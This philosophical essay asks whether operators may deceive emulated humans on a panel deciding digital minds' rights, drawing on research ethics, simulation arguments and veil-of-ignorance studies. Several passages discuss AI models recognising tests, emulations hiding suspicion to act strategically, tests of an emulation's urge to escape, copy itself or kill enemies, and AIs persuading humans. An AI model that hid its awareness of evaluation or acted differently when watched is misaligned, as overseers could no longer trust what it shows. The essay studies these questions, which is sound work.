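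A deliberator should become more confident that she is an emulation as her civilisation gets closer to running simulations of its own. Greene imagines Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will run millions of simulations of her past life. Margaret reasons that she is almost certainly inside one already, unless the original Margaret fails to finish the program or decides not to use it. A philosopher who believes it is 2060, and whose government has asked her how to treat digital minds, is in a similar position. If she thinks it would be good to consult emulated philosophers, other people have probably thought so too, and she may be one of the emulations they consulted.

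Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". A panel that reads about panels of emulations would have the same reason to worry that its own members are emulations.

The operators could keep the panel from reading about emulations. Chalmers thinks it might be easier to simulate a fairly isolated population from an earlier period, before modern travel and communications. People who believed they were living in 1750 would be unlikely to suspect a computer. But they would be poor judges of digital minds, because they would not understand what it means to pause a person, restore her from a file or run her at 1,000 times human speed. Knowing more about the subject makes it easier for the deliberators to guess what they are, but withholding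 that knowledge makes their verdict worse. *Don't Fear The Simulators* similarly argues that simulators in general have probably thought a lot about whether they are simulated themselves, so a simulation that reproduced everything except that debate would be of little use to them.

The operators could disguise the question, for example by asking how two peoples should share a country if one needs a hundred times as much as the other to survive. The panel could answer this without having heard of computers, and its answer might reveal general principles about need and equality. But the original question also depends on whether computers can be conscious and on what to do about people who can double their numbers every month. Adding those details would reveal the real question to the panel.

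The creators of the emulations could also choose donors who would be hard to convince that they had been emulated. If a donor believes that only living brains can be conscious, her emulation will notice that she is conscious and conclude that she is not an emulation. She could know everything about the technology and still not suspect the truth. But she would also begin deliberating convinced that emulations have no interests to consider.

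Suspicion alone might do little harm. Many people have read the simulation argument and carried on as before, and Bostrom thinks it should have very little effect on how we live. Greene observes that people in an unsimulated world would go through the same reasoning, so an emulation who considered the idea would be behaving no differently from a biological philosopher. The defender of the simulated planet also relied on its people continuing to work for themselves whatever they suspected.

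An emulation who suspects that she is on a panel about digital minds knows what the operators want from her and which verdict would help her, whereas someone who merely wonders if the universe is simulated has no idea what the simulators want or how to influence them. She would also have a motive to hide her suspicion, since the operators might rewind her if she mentioned it. They could then mistake a strategic panel for an impartial one. Developers face a similar difficulty when they test AI models. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, increasingly describe models that recognise when they are being tested.

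### Telling them afterwards

Greene thinks that discovery would ruin most research simulations, except those designed to study what people do when they find out. Suppose a planted belief somehow lasted until the end of the year. The operators could save the panel, run two copies of it for another week, and tell only one copy the truth. Both copies would contain the same people with the same thousand years behind them, so comparing them would be much better than comparing emulations with donors. If the two versions of each member typically differed by 3 points for unrelated reasons, the operators could use twenty pairs to measure the average effect of the news to within about 0.7 of a point, which would make a shift of 5 points obvious.

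The evidence suggests that learning what they are might change the emulations' answer, though perhaps by less than if they had known all along. Players in the mock lawsuit were less biased if they learned their roles after reading the testimony, but they gave their answers soon afterwards. The draft lottery changed the views of men who already had opinions about the war. Neither group had spent a thousand years on the question or had just learned that their families were software.

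If the answer did change, selfishness would not be the only explanation. Suppose the deceived panel thought there was a 60 per cent chance that emulations were conscious, and gave digital lives 30 per cent of future resources, but would have given them 50 per cent if it had been sure. A member who learns that she is an emulation, and knows that she is conscious, no longer doubts that emulations are conscious. She should move from 30 to 50 per cent even if she is entirely unselfish. The operators could not confirm her evidence, but if they kept the original verdict because it was impartial, they would be keeping one that the panel now had good reason to reject.

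The deception would also damage her other evidence. Elga lets Dr. Evil trust that his memories accurately record someone's life, though perhaps not his own, but only because Elga assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. A panel member whose operators had invented centuries of news could not trust her memories even that far. Her arguments about whether equals deserve equal shares might survive, but her forecasts of how societies treat powerful newcomers might rest on wars and elections that never happened. She would have to check a thousand years of notes to find out which conclusions depended on invented events.

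## Whether it would be wrong to deceive them

A panel member who found out that her operators had invented centuries of news could fairly ask them to justify it. If she has the same moral status as her donor, they need as good a reason to lie to her as they would to lie to her donor. They would probably answer that humanity's future depended on an impartial verdict, and that they had tried to give her a pleasant life.

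### What OpenMind does to Emma

Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad test answers like these on Emma, the imaginary emulation in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. A company called OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and wants to know how she would behave if she were free. It repeatedly makes her believe she has escaped into the real world and has a chance to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

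Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma, and five of them bear on concealment. The first is deception, because OpenMind deceives Emma about almost everything, mostly for other people's benefit, though they don't claim that every lie is wrong. Operators who planted a false belief in the panel would be doing the same to twenty people. OpenMind also brainwashes Emma, which goes further than deceiving her. When she starts to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the thought. Operators who removed a panel member's suspicions would be brainwashing her too, but they could avoid this by letting her suspicions grow.

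Surveillance would be harder to avoid. OpenMind watches Emma's thoughts in secret because she might behave differently if she knew. The panel's operators would likewise have to read members' private diaries, because a member who had guessed the truth might not mention it. The operators would also be confining the members. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person wrongs her however much freedom she has inside the prison. A panel member who never looks for a way out has not chosen to stay, though she may not feel confined.

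Emma also has no say in the rules that govern her. The panel's members could not knowingly use their influence on their own behalf. In that sense they are disenfranchised, though the word seems odd for people who would have more influence over the future than any voter in history. A member might vote for a strict limit on how fast emulations may run without realising that it would apply to her, whereas people who lose a referendum at least know which side they were on.

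Doubting that emulations are conscious would not excuse the operators. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance is enough to require a justification. The twenty panel members would live 20,000 years between them, so if there is a 1 per cent chance that they matter as much as humans, deceiving them is equivalent, on average, to deceiving one human for 200 years.

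The panel would still be much better off than Emma. She goes through about ten million subjective years in one stage of her testing alone, and OpenMind deletes many of her copies. Her case shows that operators have something to justify, but how much depends on what they do. A month of silence needs far less justification than an invented lifetime.

### A good life as an excuse

OpenMind might say that Emma's life is good on balance, and that without the testing she would never have existed. Bradley and Saad reply that companies would rarely pay to give emulations good lives, just as most shoppers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that lived well. They add that a good life for one version of Emma doesn't benefit the versions deleted before her. Neither reply is strong in the case of a panel of twenty, because its operators would already be spending a great deal on computers, could afford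 to make its members comfortable, and might not delete anybody.

Another of their replies does apply to the panel. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify it by saying that he once supported her large pay rise. Likewise, a pleasant virtual house would not entitle the operators to lie to the person living in it. The same reasoning shows that some wrongs are small. If the operators said nothing for a month and then told her everything, her complaint might be about as serious as that of a colleague who was misled about a meeting.

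Giving an emulation life is a better excuse for deceiving her than keeping her comfortable, but only if the operators would not have run her without the deception. If they could have run her and told her the truth, her life doesn't excuse the lie. If they would otherwise have cancelled the project, the lie has not made her worse off, since no better life was available to her, though she could still complain about how they treated her.

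### When the stakes are humanity's whole future

OpenMind could also argue that the alternative is worse, because a less scrupulous rival might build emulations first, or an untested emulation might help to overthrow humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that history is full of atrocities in which one group harmed another for its own benefit, so people should distrust such arguments by default. Companies that act on the argument about rivals also add to the danger it describes, because each one that cuts corners gives the others a reason to do the same. But Bradley and Saad don't claim that Emma's treatment could never be justified.

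Suppose concealment raised the panel's chance of reaching the right verdict by one in a thousand, and a wrong verdict would ruin the lives of eight billion people. On average, concealment would save eight million lives from ruin. Lying to twenty people seems trivial by comparison, but so does torturing them, so anyone who accepts this calculation without a limit must also accept the torture. A more moderate view would permit only a wrong that is small, necessary and likely to work. On that view, a mild deception might be acceptable, but Emma's treatment would not be.

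It is hard to show that deceiving the deliberators would make the right verdict more likely. If concealment made it less likely by one in a thousand, then by the same calculation it would ruin eight million lives. As the previous section explained, a deliberator who is certain that she is biological has as large a stake as an emulation does, but in the opposite direction. Large stakes make it more important to know whether deception would improve the verdict, but they are not evidence that it would.

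The lesser-evil argument also assumes part of the answer that the operators want from the panel. To decide that twenty digital people may be wronged for the sake of billions of biological ones, the operators have to weigh digital interests against biological interests, and they convened the panel because they did not trust themselves to do that.

### A donor who agrees in advance

The operators would have a better defence if the people they deceived had agreed to it. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma can't give valid consent, because the process that shapes her mind begins before she can agree to anything, and nobody can tell her the facts without ending the deception. Because the procedure is not for her benefit, they would also want unusually good evidence of consent, as doctors do before taking a kidney from someone who is donating it to a stranger.

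A donor is in a much better position to consent, because she exists before the scan and the operators can explain the whole plan to her. She might agree, for example, to thirty subjective years of concealment, followed by the truth and a guaranteed retirement, but problems arise once her emulation wakes up.

If the emulation remembers agreeing, she knows that someone with exactly her memories was going to be deceived. According to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, patients who agreed to unspecified deception in a drug trial would try to guess which part of the study was false, and this would affect the results unpredictably. A panel member could do the same, and would have decades to guess. But if the operators remove the memory, she can't hold them to the thirty years or withdraw from an agreement she doesn't know about.

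A large pool of volunteers might solve this. Suppose 1,000 people agree that the operators may scan them at some unannounced time, and the operators emulate only twenty of them, using a scanner that leaves them alive. The 1,000 originals and the twenty emulations would all remember agreeing. If each thought she was equally likely to be any of the 1,020, she would think there was about a 2 per cent chance that she was an emulation. Any of them could withdraw at any time, and the operators would then have to tell her the truth and let her leave.

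The consent would be reasonably good, but the panel would not be impartial. Its members would be 98 per cent confident that they were biological, so they would have almost as much at stake as a biological human. To make them undecided about whether they were biological, the operators would need to emulate all 1,000 volunteers. By the LessWrong analysis's estimate, that would take half the world's AI chips even at ordinary human speed.

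### Whether her consent binds the copy

All this assumes that a donor can consent on behalf of her emulation. If the two are the same person, the emulation herself agreed to be deceived. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) notes that in that case people could also arrange protection for their emulated lives before the scan. But if the emulation is a new person, the donor has agreed to let somebody else be deceived. A woman cannot give away her twin sister's kidney, however alike they are. Parents can consent to an operation for their child, but only for the child's good.

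The donor's agreement would seem least fair if she survived the scan. She would collect her fee and go home knowing what she was, while her emulation bore all the burdens of the agreement. Even if they had been one person before the scan, that would hardly make this division fair. It also wouldn't settle how long the donor's promise binds the emulation. People are usually allowed to leave an experiment they agreed to join last week, so it would be strange to hold an emulation to something her donor signed eight centuries ago.

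The agreement is still some evidence of what the emulation would accept, because on her first morning she has the same values as her donor. Operators could get better evidence by asking her. Lukas Finnveden suggests in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that companies that deceive AI systems as a safety measure should tell some copies and let them object or negotiate. The operators could similarly make a second copy of each panel member after ten years, tell her the truth, and ask whether the deception of the first should continue. Unlike the donor, she would know what those ten years had been like. But she would also be another person with a claim to go on living, and she would no longer be deceived herself when she judged whether the deception should continue.

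### Rules for deceiving people in experiments

The American Psychological Association's standard 8.07 allows psychologists to deceive research participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers may not deceive participants about anything the researchers reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) quotes and criticises this standard.

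The panel's question is valuable enough, but the operators would still have to show that honest methods could not work. Telling a woman that she had spent thirty years married to a program would also likely cause her severe distress. The standard would probably rule out most planted beliefs, though it might permit withholding the truth for a few weeks.

The right to withdraw data would let panel members remove their arguments and votes after learning that they were emulations. If each of the twenty members had a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance that all twenty contributions survived would be only 12 per cent. Members whose arguments had favoured biological humans would have the most reason to withdraw them, so the self-interest that the operators had tried to keep out of the verdict could still affect it.

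American universities add their own rules. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* permits deception only in procedures whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine examination. Some low-risk studies are exempt from the usual ethics requirements only if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's purpose.

Miller and colleagues think that such advance agreement should be normal. They consider standard 8.07 too weak because it lets researchers hide that they use deception at all, and some people would refuse to take part if they knew. Explaining everything afterwards does not repair this, just as people who are compensated for negligence have still had their rights infringed. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, had called the remedy "second order consent", and the later paper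 calls it *authorized deception*. Researchers state in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has checked the form's account of the main risks, and that they will explain the deception afterwards.

Researchers worry that the warning will make people suspicious and spoil the results. The little evidence that Miller and colleagues found was reassuring. In one experiment, psychologists told students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students they had warned that experiments occasionally involve deception were just as anxious as the others. In another, 68 students read transcripts of a rape trial, and some received a false report of the jury's verdict. Warning students that the researchers might misinform them did not change whom they held responsible. But psychology students may expect deception anyway, and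 these students had no reason to spend years trying to uncover it.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, objects that consent to be deceived about "certain aspects" of a study is too vague. He suggests naming the subject of the deception. Poker players, for example, accept that their opponents will bluff about their cards, but not that they will hide cards up their sleeves. Naming the subject would not help the panel's operators, because a consent form with the words "we may mislead you about what you are" would reveal the secret. Um also suggests listing the possibilities without saying which is true, as when a researcher tells patients that a pill is either a medicine or sugar.

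A donor who agrees not to know whether she will wake as herself or as an emulation is in the same position as those patients. The operators tell her nothing false, and she has accepted both outcomes. Of the three kinds of concealment, only this one fits comfortably within research ethics, although the emulation may dispute whether her donor could consent on her behalf.

Um also explains that the operators could not simply plan to apologise, because their apology is not sincere if they would do the same again whenever it was useful. Taking money without asking is theft, even if the owner would have lent it.

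### Dependence on the operators

Miller and colleagues are particularly uneasy about an experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome. The researchers told the women that all the treatments were proven drugs, when some were placebos, and the women's usual doctor carried out the study. Patients need to be able to trust their own doctor, and an emulation depends on her operators for far more than medical care.

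Chomanski calls someone extremely vulnerable if she needs something in order to flourish and can get it from only one source, which is free to refuse. Small children are almost this vulnerable until they grow up, and airline passengers choose to trust a pilot with their lives. An emulation, by contrast, might remain as dependent as a small child her whole life, despite having an adult's understanding and never having chosen to be dependent.

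Chomanski thinks that whether it is wrong to make someone so vulnerable depends on what other people are likely to do to her. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child, on condition that Balthasar controls a device in the child's body that can alter its moods and intelligence or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but should refuse in a world of sadists. In the real world the answer depends on institutions, and Chomanski doubts existing ones. He cites studies that found no benefit to children from official investigations of abuse, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments.

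He would rather give emulations the means to leave. If they earned money, they could pay competing agencies to protect them and switch when one did badly, or they could choose which country to belong to. Concealment would make this impossible, because a panel member can't switch agencies if she doesn't know she needs one. Even gentle operators who only stayed silent would remove her main defence against less gentle ones. If new managers took over in the panel's third century and began editing members' memories, the members wouldn't know whom to complain to.

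Donors could hire an agency before the scan and give it the power to inspect the computers and stop the project. That would be an improvement, and the operators ought to insist on it. But the agency's clients could never report a problem or dismiss it for laziness, so somebody would have to watch the agency too.

### What a contented victim loses

Suppose the operators are kind and nobody ever finds out. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers argues that we can live a good life in a simulation. He believes that simulated objects are real things made of digital information, so someone in a simulation who thinks there is a table in front of her is right. He is tempted by the view that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one if the two worlds have the same structure and corresponding minds.

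A deceived panel would probably not meet that condition. Its members would have each other, but their husbands and friends might be simple imitations. Chalmers agrees that a world in which nobody else is conscious would be very bad for most people. He thinks it would be bad because of the absence of other minds, rather than a lack of knowledge about them. A panel member married to an unconscious imitation would therefore have lost something important, however happy she felt. The operators could give her a full emulation of her husband instead, but then they would be deceiving him too.

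Many people also want their beliefs and efforts to connect with the real world, regardless of how this makes them feel. The standard test is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which would give its user any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank. Someone who refuses to plug in wants to write the novel, not just feel that she has. Um bases the right not to be deceived partly on this interest in contact with reality.

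People differ in how much they care about living in the real world. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the simulation, but in other versions people divided about evenly. Operators choosing donors to deliberate about humanity's values would presumably pick people who cared a great deal about the truth, and deception would harm those people most.

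She would also have wasted any years she spent studying invented news. Chalmers's defence of simulated tables does not cover this news, because the events it reported did not happen in the simulation either. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) makes a similar point about a simulation of a single city, with fake news from everywhere else. Its residents would be wrong about much of what they took for granted.

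Her one advantage over the user of an experience machine would be that her work really mattered, because the operators meant to act on it. She might die in the simulation believing that nobody had read her books, when the operators were about to use them to decide the future of the species.

Schwitzgebel's other objection may be more serious for the operators. He argues that people who create a world owe benevolence to those who live in it, and that suffering they could have prevented is worse than suffering that nobody caused. It is worse, for example, for a child to die of neglect than in an accident that nobody could foresee. A long deception would require the operators to hurt the panel members as well as lie to them. To simulate ordinary human lives for decades, the operators would have to give the members toothache and arthritis, and decide when their parents died. If they spared everyone,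 the members would soon wonder why nobody was ever ill.

### Defending the verdict in public

People who have to live under the verdict will want to know how the panel reached it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive being made public. Some deceptions pass this test. For example, voters can approve of undercover policing without knowing who the officers are. A parliament could likewise debate and authorise a concealed panel before the donors were scanned.

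Approval would be harder to get afterwards from the side that lost. Suppose the panel's members believed they were biological and gave digital lives 45 per cent of future resources. Biological humans would have good reason to accept this, because the members had ruled against what they thought was their own interest. If the panel gave digital lives only 5 per cent, digital minds could object that the operators had taken twenty of their people, convinced them that they belonged to the other side, and then asked them to divide the resources using invented evidence. The members might also reject their verdict once they learned the truth.

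People have to judge the verdict largely by how it was produced, because nobody would have needed a panel if the public could check the answer. The method therefore matters, although a defender could say that a correct division is correct however the operators obtained it. The operators could try to hide their method, but they would have to keep it secret for as long as the verdict remained in force, and some of the people trying to uncover it might think 1,000 times faster than the operators.

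### What later digital minds would learn

Today's AI developers already have a version of this problem. Redwood Research's essay points out that humans control what AI systems remember and perceive, and regularly test them in made-up situations, so an AI may reasonably mistake a genuine offer for another test. Suppose it could give up something it values at 20 for a promised 100. It should accept only if it thinks at least one such offer in five is real. If its developers have made nine false offers for every true one, it will refuse the true one too, and both sides will lose.

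Finnveden considers experiments that deceive AIs too valuable to give up entirely, and his examples of useful ones include making an AI believe that it is human. Rather than rule out all deception, he would protect the situations where trust matters most, such as offers of payment, requests for consent and evidence about how well people treat AI. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules for an imaginary company. The company may create models that do not know they are AIs, but it promises not to make them deceptive offers of cooperation. It also keeps records of the models it has deceived so that it can compensate them later.

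By this standard, the panel's operators would need to be careful even about the invitation. If they asked a deceived philosopher to help settle humanity's future and promised that she would live to see the results, they would make the kind of false offer that Forethought wants to rule out. Compensation might not satisfy her. Um thinks that planning to pay someone for a deliberate wrong can add an insult to it. Finnveden supports compensation mainly on practical grounds, because an AI that expects to be repaid for any harm has less to fear from trusting what humans say.

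Lying to the first panel would damage the operators' credibility with a second. The new donors would have read about the first panel, so their emulations would wake up knowing that the same people had lied to twenty others for a thousand years. The operators might promise to keep every member running whatever she concluded, but that could remove her fear of deletion only if she believed them.

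## Ways to manage the stake without deception

Operators could protect fully informed emulations by settling what will happen to each of them before the deliberation starts. American federal judges, who often rule against the government that pays them, have a similar protection. The Constitution lets them keep their posts for life unless they misbehave, and it forbids Congress to cut their pay while they serve.

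### A guaranteed future

The operators might promise each member of the twenty-donor panel another 1,000 subjective years of life, ownership of her file, a veto over any copying or editing, and a vote. She would get all of this whatever the panel concluded. She would no longer need to support digital rights to avoid deletion, or oppose them to please the operators.

But a member who can't lose anything from a verdict may still gain from it. If she is guaranteed 1,000 years of life, and a verdict for digital lives would make computing plentiful enough for her to live 5,000, she still has 4,000 years at stake. Federal judges have a similar interest in future pay rises. In *United States v. Will*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could cancel a rise before it took effect, though not afterwards.

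Operators could bar members from benefiting from their own verdict, but members would then have fewer rights than other emulations. It would be fairer to compensate them if the panel ruled against digital lives. A fund would then add 4,000 years to each member's 1,000, so she would get 5,000 whichever way the panel ruled. The verdict might prohibit using so much computing power on emulations, in which case the operators would have to exempt the twenty members.

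Members with a guarantee would be a small privileged class. They might overlook the needs of ordinary emulations, just as people with secure pensions can forget what it is like to have none. The guarantee also would not reduce any loyalty they felt to other digital minds.

### Whether they could believe the promise

An emulation can't independently check a promise that her fate won't depend on the verdict, because she sees only what the owner of her computer lets her see. A human judge can check her bank account and hire a lawyer, but the contract on an emulation's screen could be a forgery. The operators would also have less reason to keep the promise once they had the verdict, because the panel would still be using expensive chips and would have nothing left to offer. If a member thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will keep it, and that otherwise her fate will depend on the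 verdict, she still has a fifth of her original stake.

The emulation's best evidence about the terms would be her donor's memories. If the donor negotiated the terms before the scan, with a lawyer the donor chose, the emulation would remember doing so. She could trust that memory unless she suspected the operators of editing it.

The donors could also insist that trustees in several countries keep backups of the emulations. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems, so that people can compensate them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of a system's running cost on this might be reasonable. With outside backups, operators could not get rid of an emulation just by deleting her. But a thief could steal a backup and run it, and an emulation restored from a week-old backup would lose nineteen years of her life.

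The donors and operators could also use what Bostrom and Shulman call a *treaty bot*, an AI that enforces an agreement. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a flaw that the other has hidden in it. If the less skilled party can build a working bot, it could do so alone and let the more skilled party inspect it. Before the scan, the donors would be the less skilled party. After a few centuries the panel might be more skilled than the operators, but it would have to inspect the bot through a computer that the operators controlled. The donors would therefore be wise to have their own experts build the bot before the scan.

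A promise would be easier to believe if it had to last for less calendar time. At human speed, 1,000 subjective years take 1,000 calendar years, and the promise would have to survive every war, election and bankruptcy in that period. If the risk of a breach were one in a thousand each calendar year, the promise would have a 37 per cent chance of being kept. At the panel's speed, the operators could deliver the same 1,000 years in one calendar year, and the chance would be 99.9 per cent. This advantage would shrink if politics also sped up. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property came at their historical rate but on digital timescales, anyone living a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them.

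### Taking digital minds off the agenda

Judges with a stake in a case can leave it to a colleague. Operators could similarly stop the panel from considering digital minds, but the twenty-donor panel would then have nothing to discuss. The operators would have to ask it something else, but most of the important long-term questions also affect digital minds.

| Question | How digital minds come into it |
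|---|---|
| Who should receive a basic income? | They could be the cheapest recipients and the fastest-growing group |
| Who should vote? | Copying could make them a majority within a few years |
| Who should own resources in space? | They could use those resources without air, food or farmland |
| Is it good to create more happy people? | They may be the easiest people to create |
| What makes a life go well? | If satisfied preferences are enough, someone could design minds that only want there to be at least fourteen stars |
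| Which animals can suffer? | A theory that answers this may also say whether computers can |
| How can societies prevent catastrophes? | Governments may have to inspect every computer that could house a digital mind |

The fourteen stars are an example from Shulman and Bostrom. Even the question of what we owe the dead may not be entirely free of the panel's own interests, because Bostrom and Shulman mention building replicas of dead people as one possible way to benefit the dead. The panel could still discuss how biological humans should punish criminals or raise children, but those questions would not be reason enough to build twenty emulations.

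Banning discussion of digital minds would not keep the members' interests out of their answers either. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care without using their race. It estimated how ill they were from the cost of their past treatment. Because health services had spent less on Black patients, it gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. A panel that could not mention digital minds might likewise recommend giving resources to whoever gains the most from each unit of energy, which could give digital minds nearly everything.

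Ignoring a group can also harm it. Hertwig and colleagues point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex makes women look more dangerous than they are, and courts may detain more of them. Similarly, a panel that planned the world's electricity supply without considering digital minds might leave them without power. If the operators gave the forbidden questions to biological humans instead, the people answering would have the opposite stake.

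### A second panel of biological humans

The operators could instead let the emulations consider everything but give a veto to a second panel of, say, 100 biological humans. This panel would study the same question, and no verdict would take effect until both panels agreed. That would prevent the emulations from awarding digital minds half the galaxy on their own, and the biological humans from leaving digital minds with nothing. Each panel would also have a strong motive to find flaws in the other's arguments.

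The difference in speed would make the negotiation strange. While the biological panel discussed a proposal for one eight-hour day, the emulations would experience eleven months in which to prepare their reply. If each of the twenty emulations wrote one page a week in its own time, together they would produce about a million pages in a calendar year. One person reading 200 pages a day would need fourteen years to read them all. The biological panel could divide the reading and finish in under two months, but each member would have read only 1 per cent of the total.

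The emulations could also spend years practising how to persuade the other side. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest that people deal with such systems through special interfaces or "guardian AIs". An AI assistant could protect the biological panel from manipulation and summarise the million pages. But an assistant that can judge the arguments might itself be a digital mind with an interest in the verdict.

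Pausing the emulations would be simpler. The operators could run them for ten subjective years, which takes less than four days, and then pause them for a month while the biological panel read their work and replied. A hundred such rounds would give the emulations their full 1,000 years and take a little over nine calendar years. Pausing would also protect the emulations, because if they kept running during a one-month adjournment, they would wait 83 subjective years for an answer and might accept a bad offer just to end the wait.

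The outcome would depend heavily on what happened if the panels failed to agree, so whoever set that default would have more influence than either panel. Suppose the biological panel wants digital lives to have 10 per cent of future resources, the emulated panel wants 45, and each cares only about how close the result is to its own figure. If failure means digital lives get nothing, the biological panel will accept anything up to 20 per cent, because 20 is no further from 10 than zero is. The panels should then settle between 10 and 20. If failure means digital lives get 50 per cent, the emulations can refuse anything below 40, and the settlement should fall between 40 and 45.

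A veto also protects only the groups that have one. The two panels could easily agree, for instance, to restrict minds designed from scratch.

### The donors' answers

To use its veto well, the biological panel would need to know whether the emulations had changed their minds because they learned something or because they had grown loyal to digital minds. The operators could help by asking the donors detailed questions before the scan and sealing their answers. Whenever an emulation came to disagree with her donor, she would have to write down her new view and the fact or argument that persuaded her.

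The donors should answer before they know whether the operators will scan them. A woman who expects to wake up next week as an emulation already has a reason to favour emulations. The operators could avoid this by questioning 1,000 candidates and then choosing 20 by lottery, so that each candidate answered knowing she had only a 2 per cent chance of being scanned.

The operators could also test the emulations' written reasons by showing them to the 980 candidates they did not scan. If the candidates originally gave digital lives 20 per cent on average and the emulations ended up at 45, the gap would be 25 points. If the readers then moved to 35 per cent, the reasons would account for 15 of those points. The other 10 might come from the emulations' stake, from the readers' own stake, or from arguments that take longer than a month to understand.

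Stating an opinion first may also make people less selfish. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, had people make 36 choices between keeping the most money for themselves and giving up 10 tokens to raise or lower another person's income. Some participants had to say what they thought was morally right before learning whether they would make the choices or receive the results. They were willing to give up 92 per cent more money than participants who weren't asked, though they still chose more selfishly than they had said was right.

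Their choices were also 33 per cent more polarised, because some people gave up money to increase the total and others to make incomes more equal. An emulation who remembered her donor's sealed answers might feel similarly bound by them, which might make the panel disagree more.

Requiring explanations would expose someone who had drifted into loyalty without noticing. It would work less well against self-serving reasoning, which comes with plenty of explanations. It also gives too much weight to the donors' opinions, which they formed with a biological human's stake and no experience of life as an emulation. If the operators rejected every change that failed to convince biological readers, they would be left with the donors' initial opinions, which they could have collected without building emulations.

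### Imagining not knowing

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are those people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Because they could not favour themselves, they would have to consider everyone's interests. The emulations know what they are, but they could still ask what they would want if they did not know whether they would be biological or digital.

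*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether this kind of exercise changes people's moral judgements. In one experiment, described in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019), participants had to decide whether to take one patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. Half of them first imagined that they had a one in ten chance of being the patient and a nine in ten chance of being a victim, and this half was more likely to save the nine.

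In another experiment, Americans chose whether $200 should go to a charity that could use it to cure two people of blindness in India or to one that could cure one person in the United States. Marketplace (2020) reports that the veil group imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians and a one-in-three chance of being the American. They chose the Indian charity more often. The researchers paid out $200 according to one participant's choice.

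A study of ventilator allocation comes closer to the panel's situation, because its participants knew which side they were on. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being either patient.

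| Participants' age | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between young and old. But the figures for the oldest group come from only 73 people without the exercise and 37 with it, because Huang and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a comprehension question. When they included these people, approval in the oldest group rose from 33 to 55 per cent. The patients were also imaginary, so an older participant lost nothing by being generous to the young.

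Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 people. Participants played a game in groups of four, with each player harvesting trees from a different field, and some fields were much richer than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible. Participants expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest, so they had something real to lose, and some really did not know which field they would get when they had to choose the assistant's rule.

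In four of the five studies, these people were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The exception was a study that called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new field and asked them to choose again for an imaginary second round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now have gained by switching, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest but would now have gained by switching, the veil group were no more likely than the others to keep their choice (29 per cent compared with 33 per cent).

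Real ignorance can make even a selfish person impartial, because she cannot tell which choice will benefit her, but imagined ignorance only works on someone who is willing to be impartial. An emulation who imagines ignorance still knows which answer would help her, so she could do the exercise carelessly or misreport the result. Some orchestras audition musicians behind a screen for the same reason, so that they don't have to rely on judges to disregard who is playing. But the exercise may still help sincere people notice their bias. *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) found that people made fewer selfish choices when reminded that they had an equal chance of being on the receiving end, though it notes that other studies of the veil have found mixed effects or none.

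An emulation has an advantage over the people in these experiments because it remembers being a biological human, at least for the first few centuries, whereas a 25-year-old can only guess what it is like to be 65.

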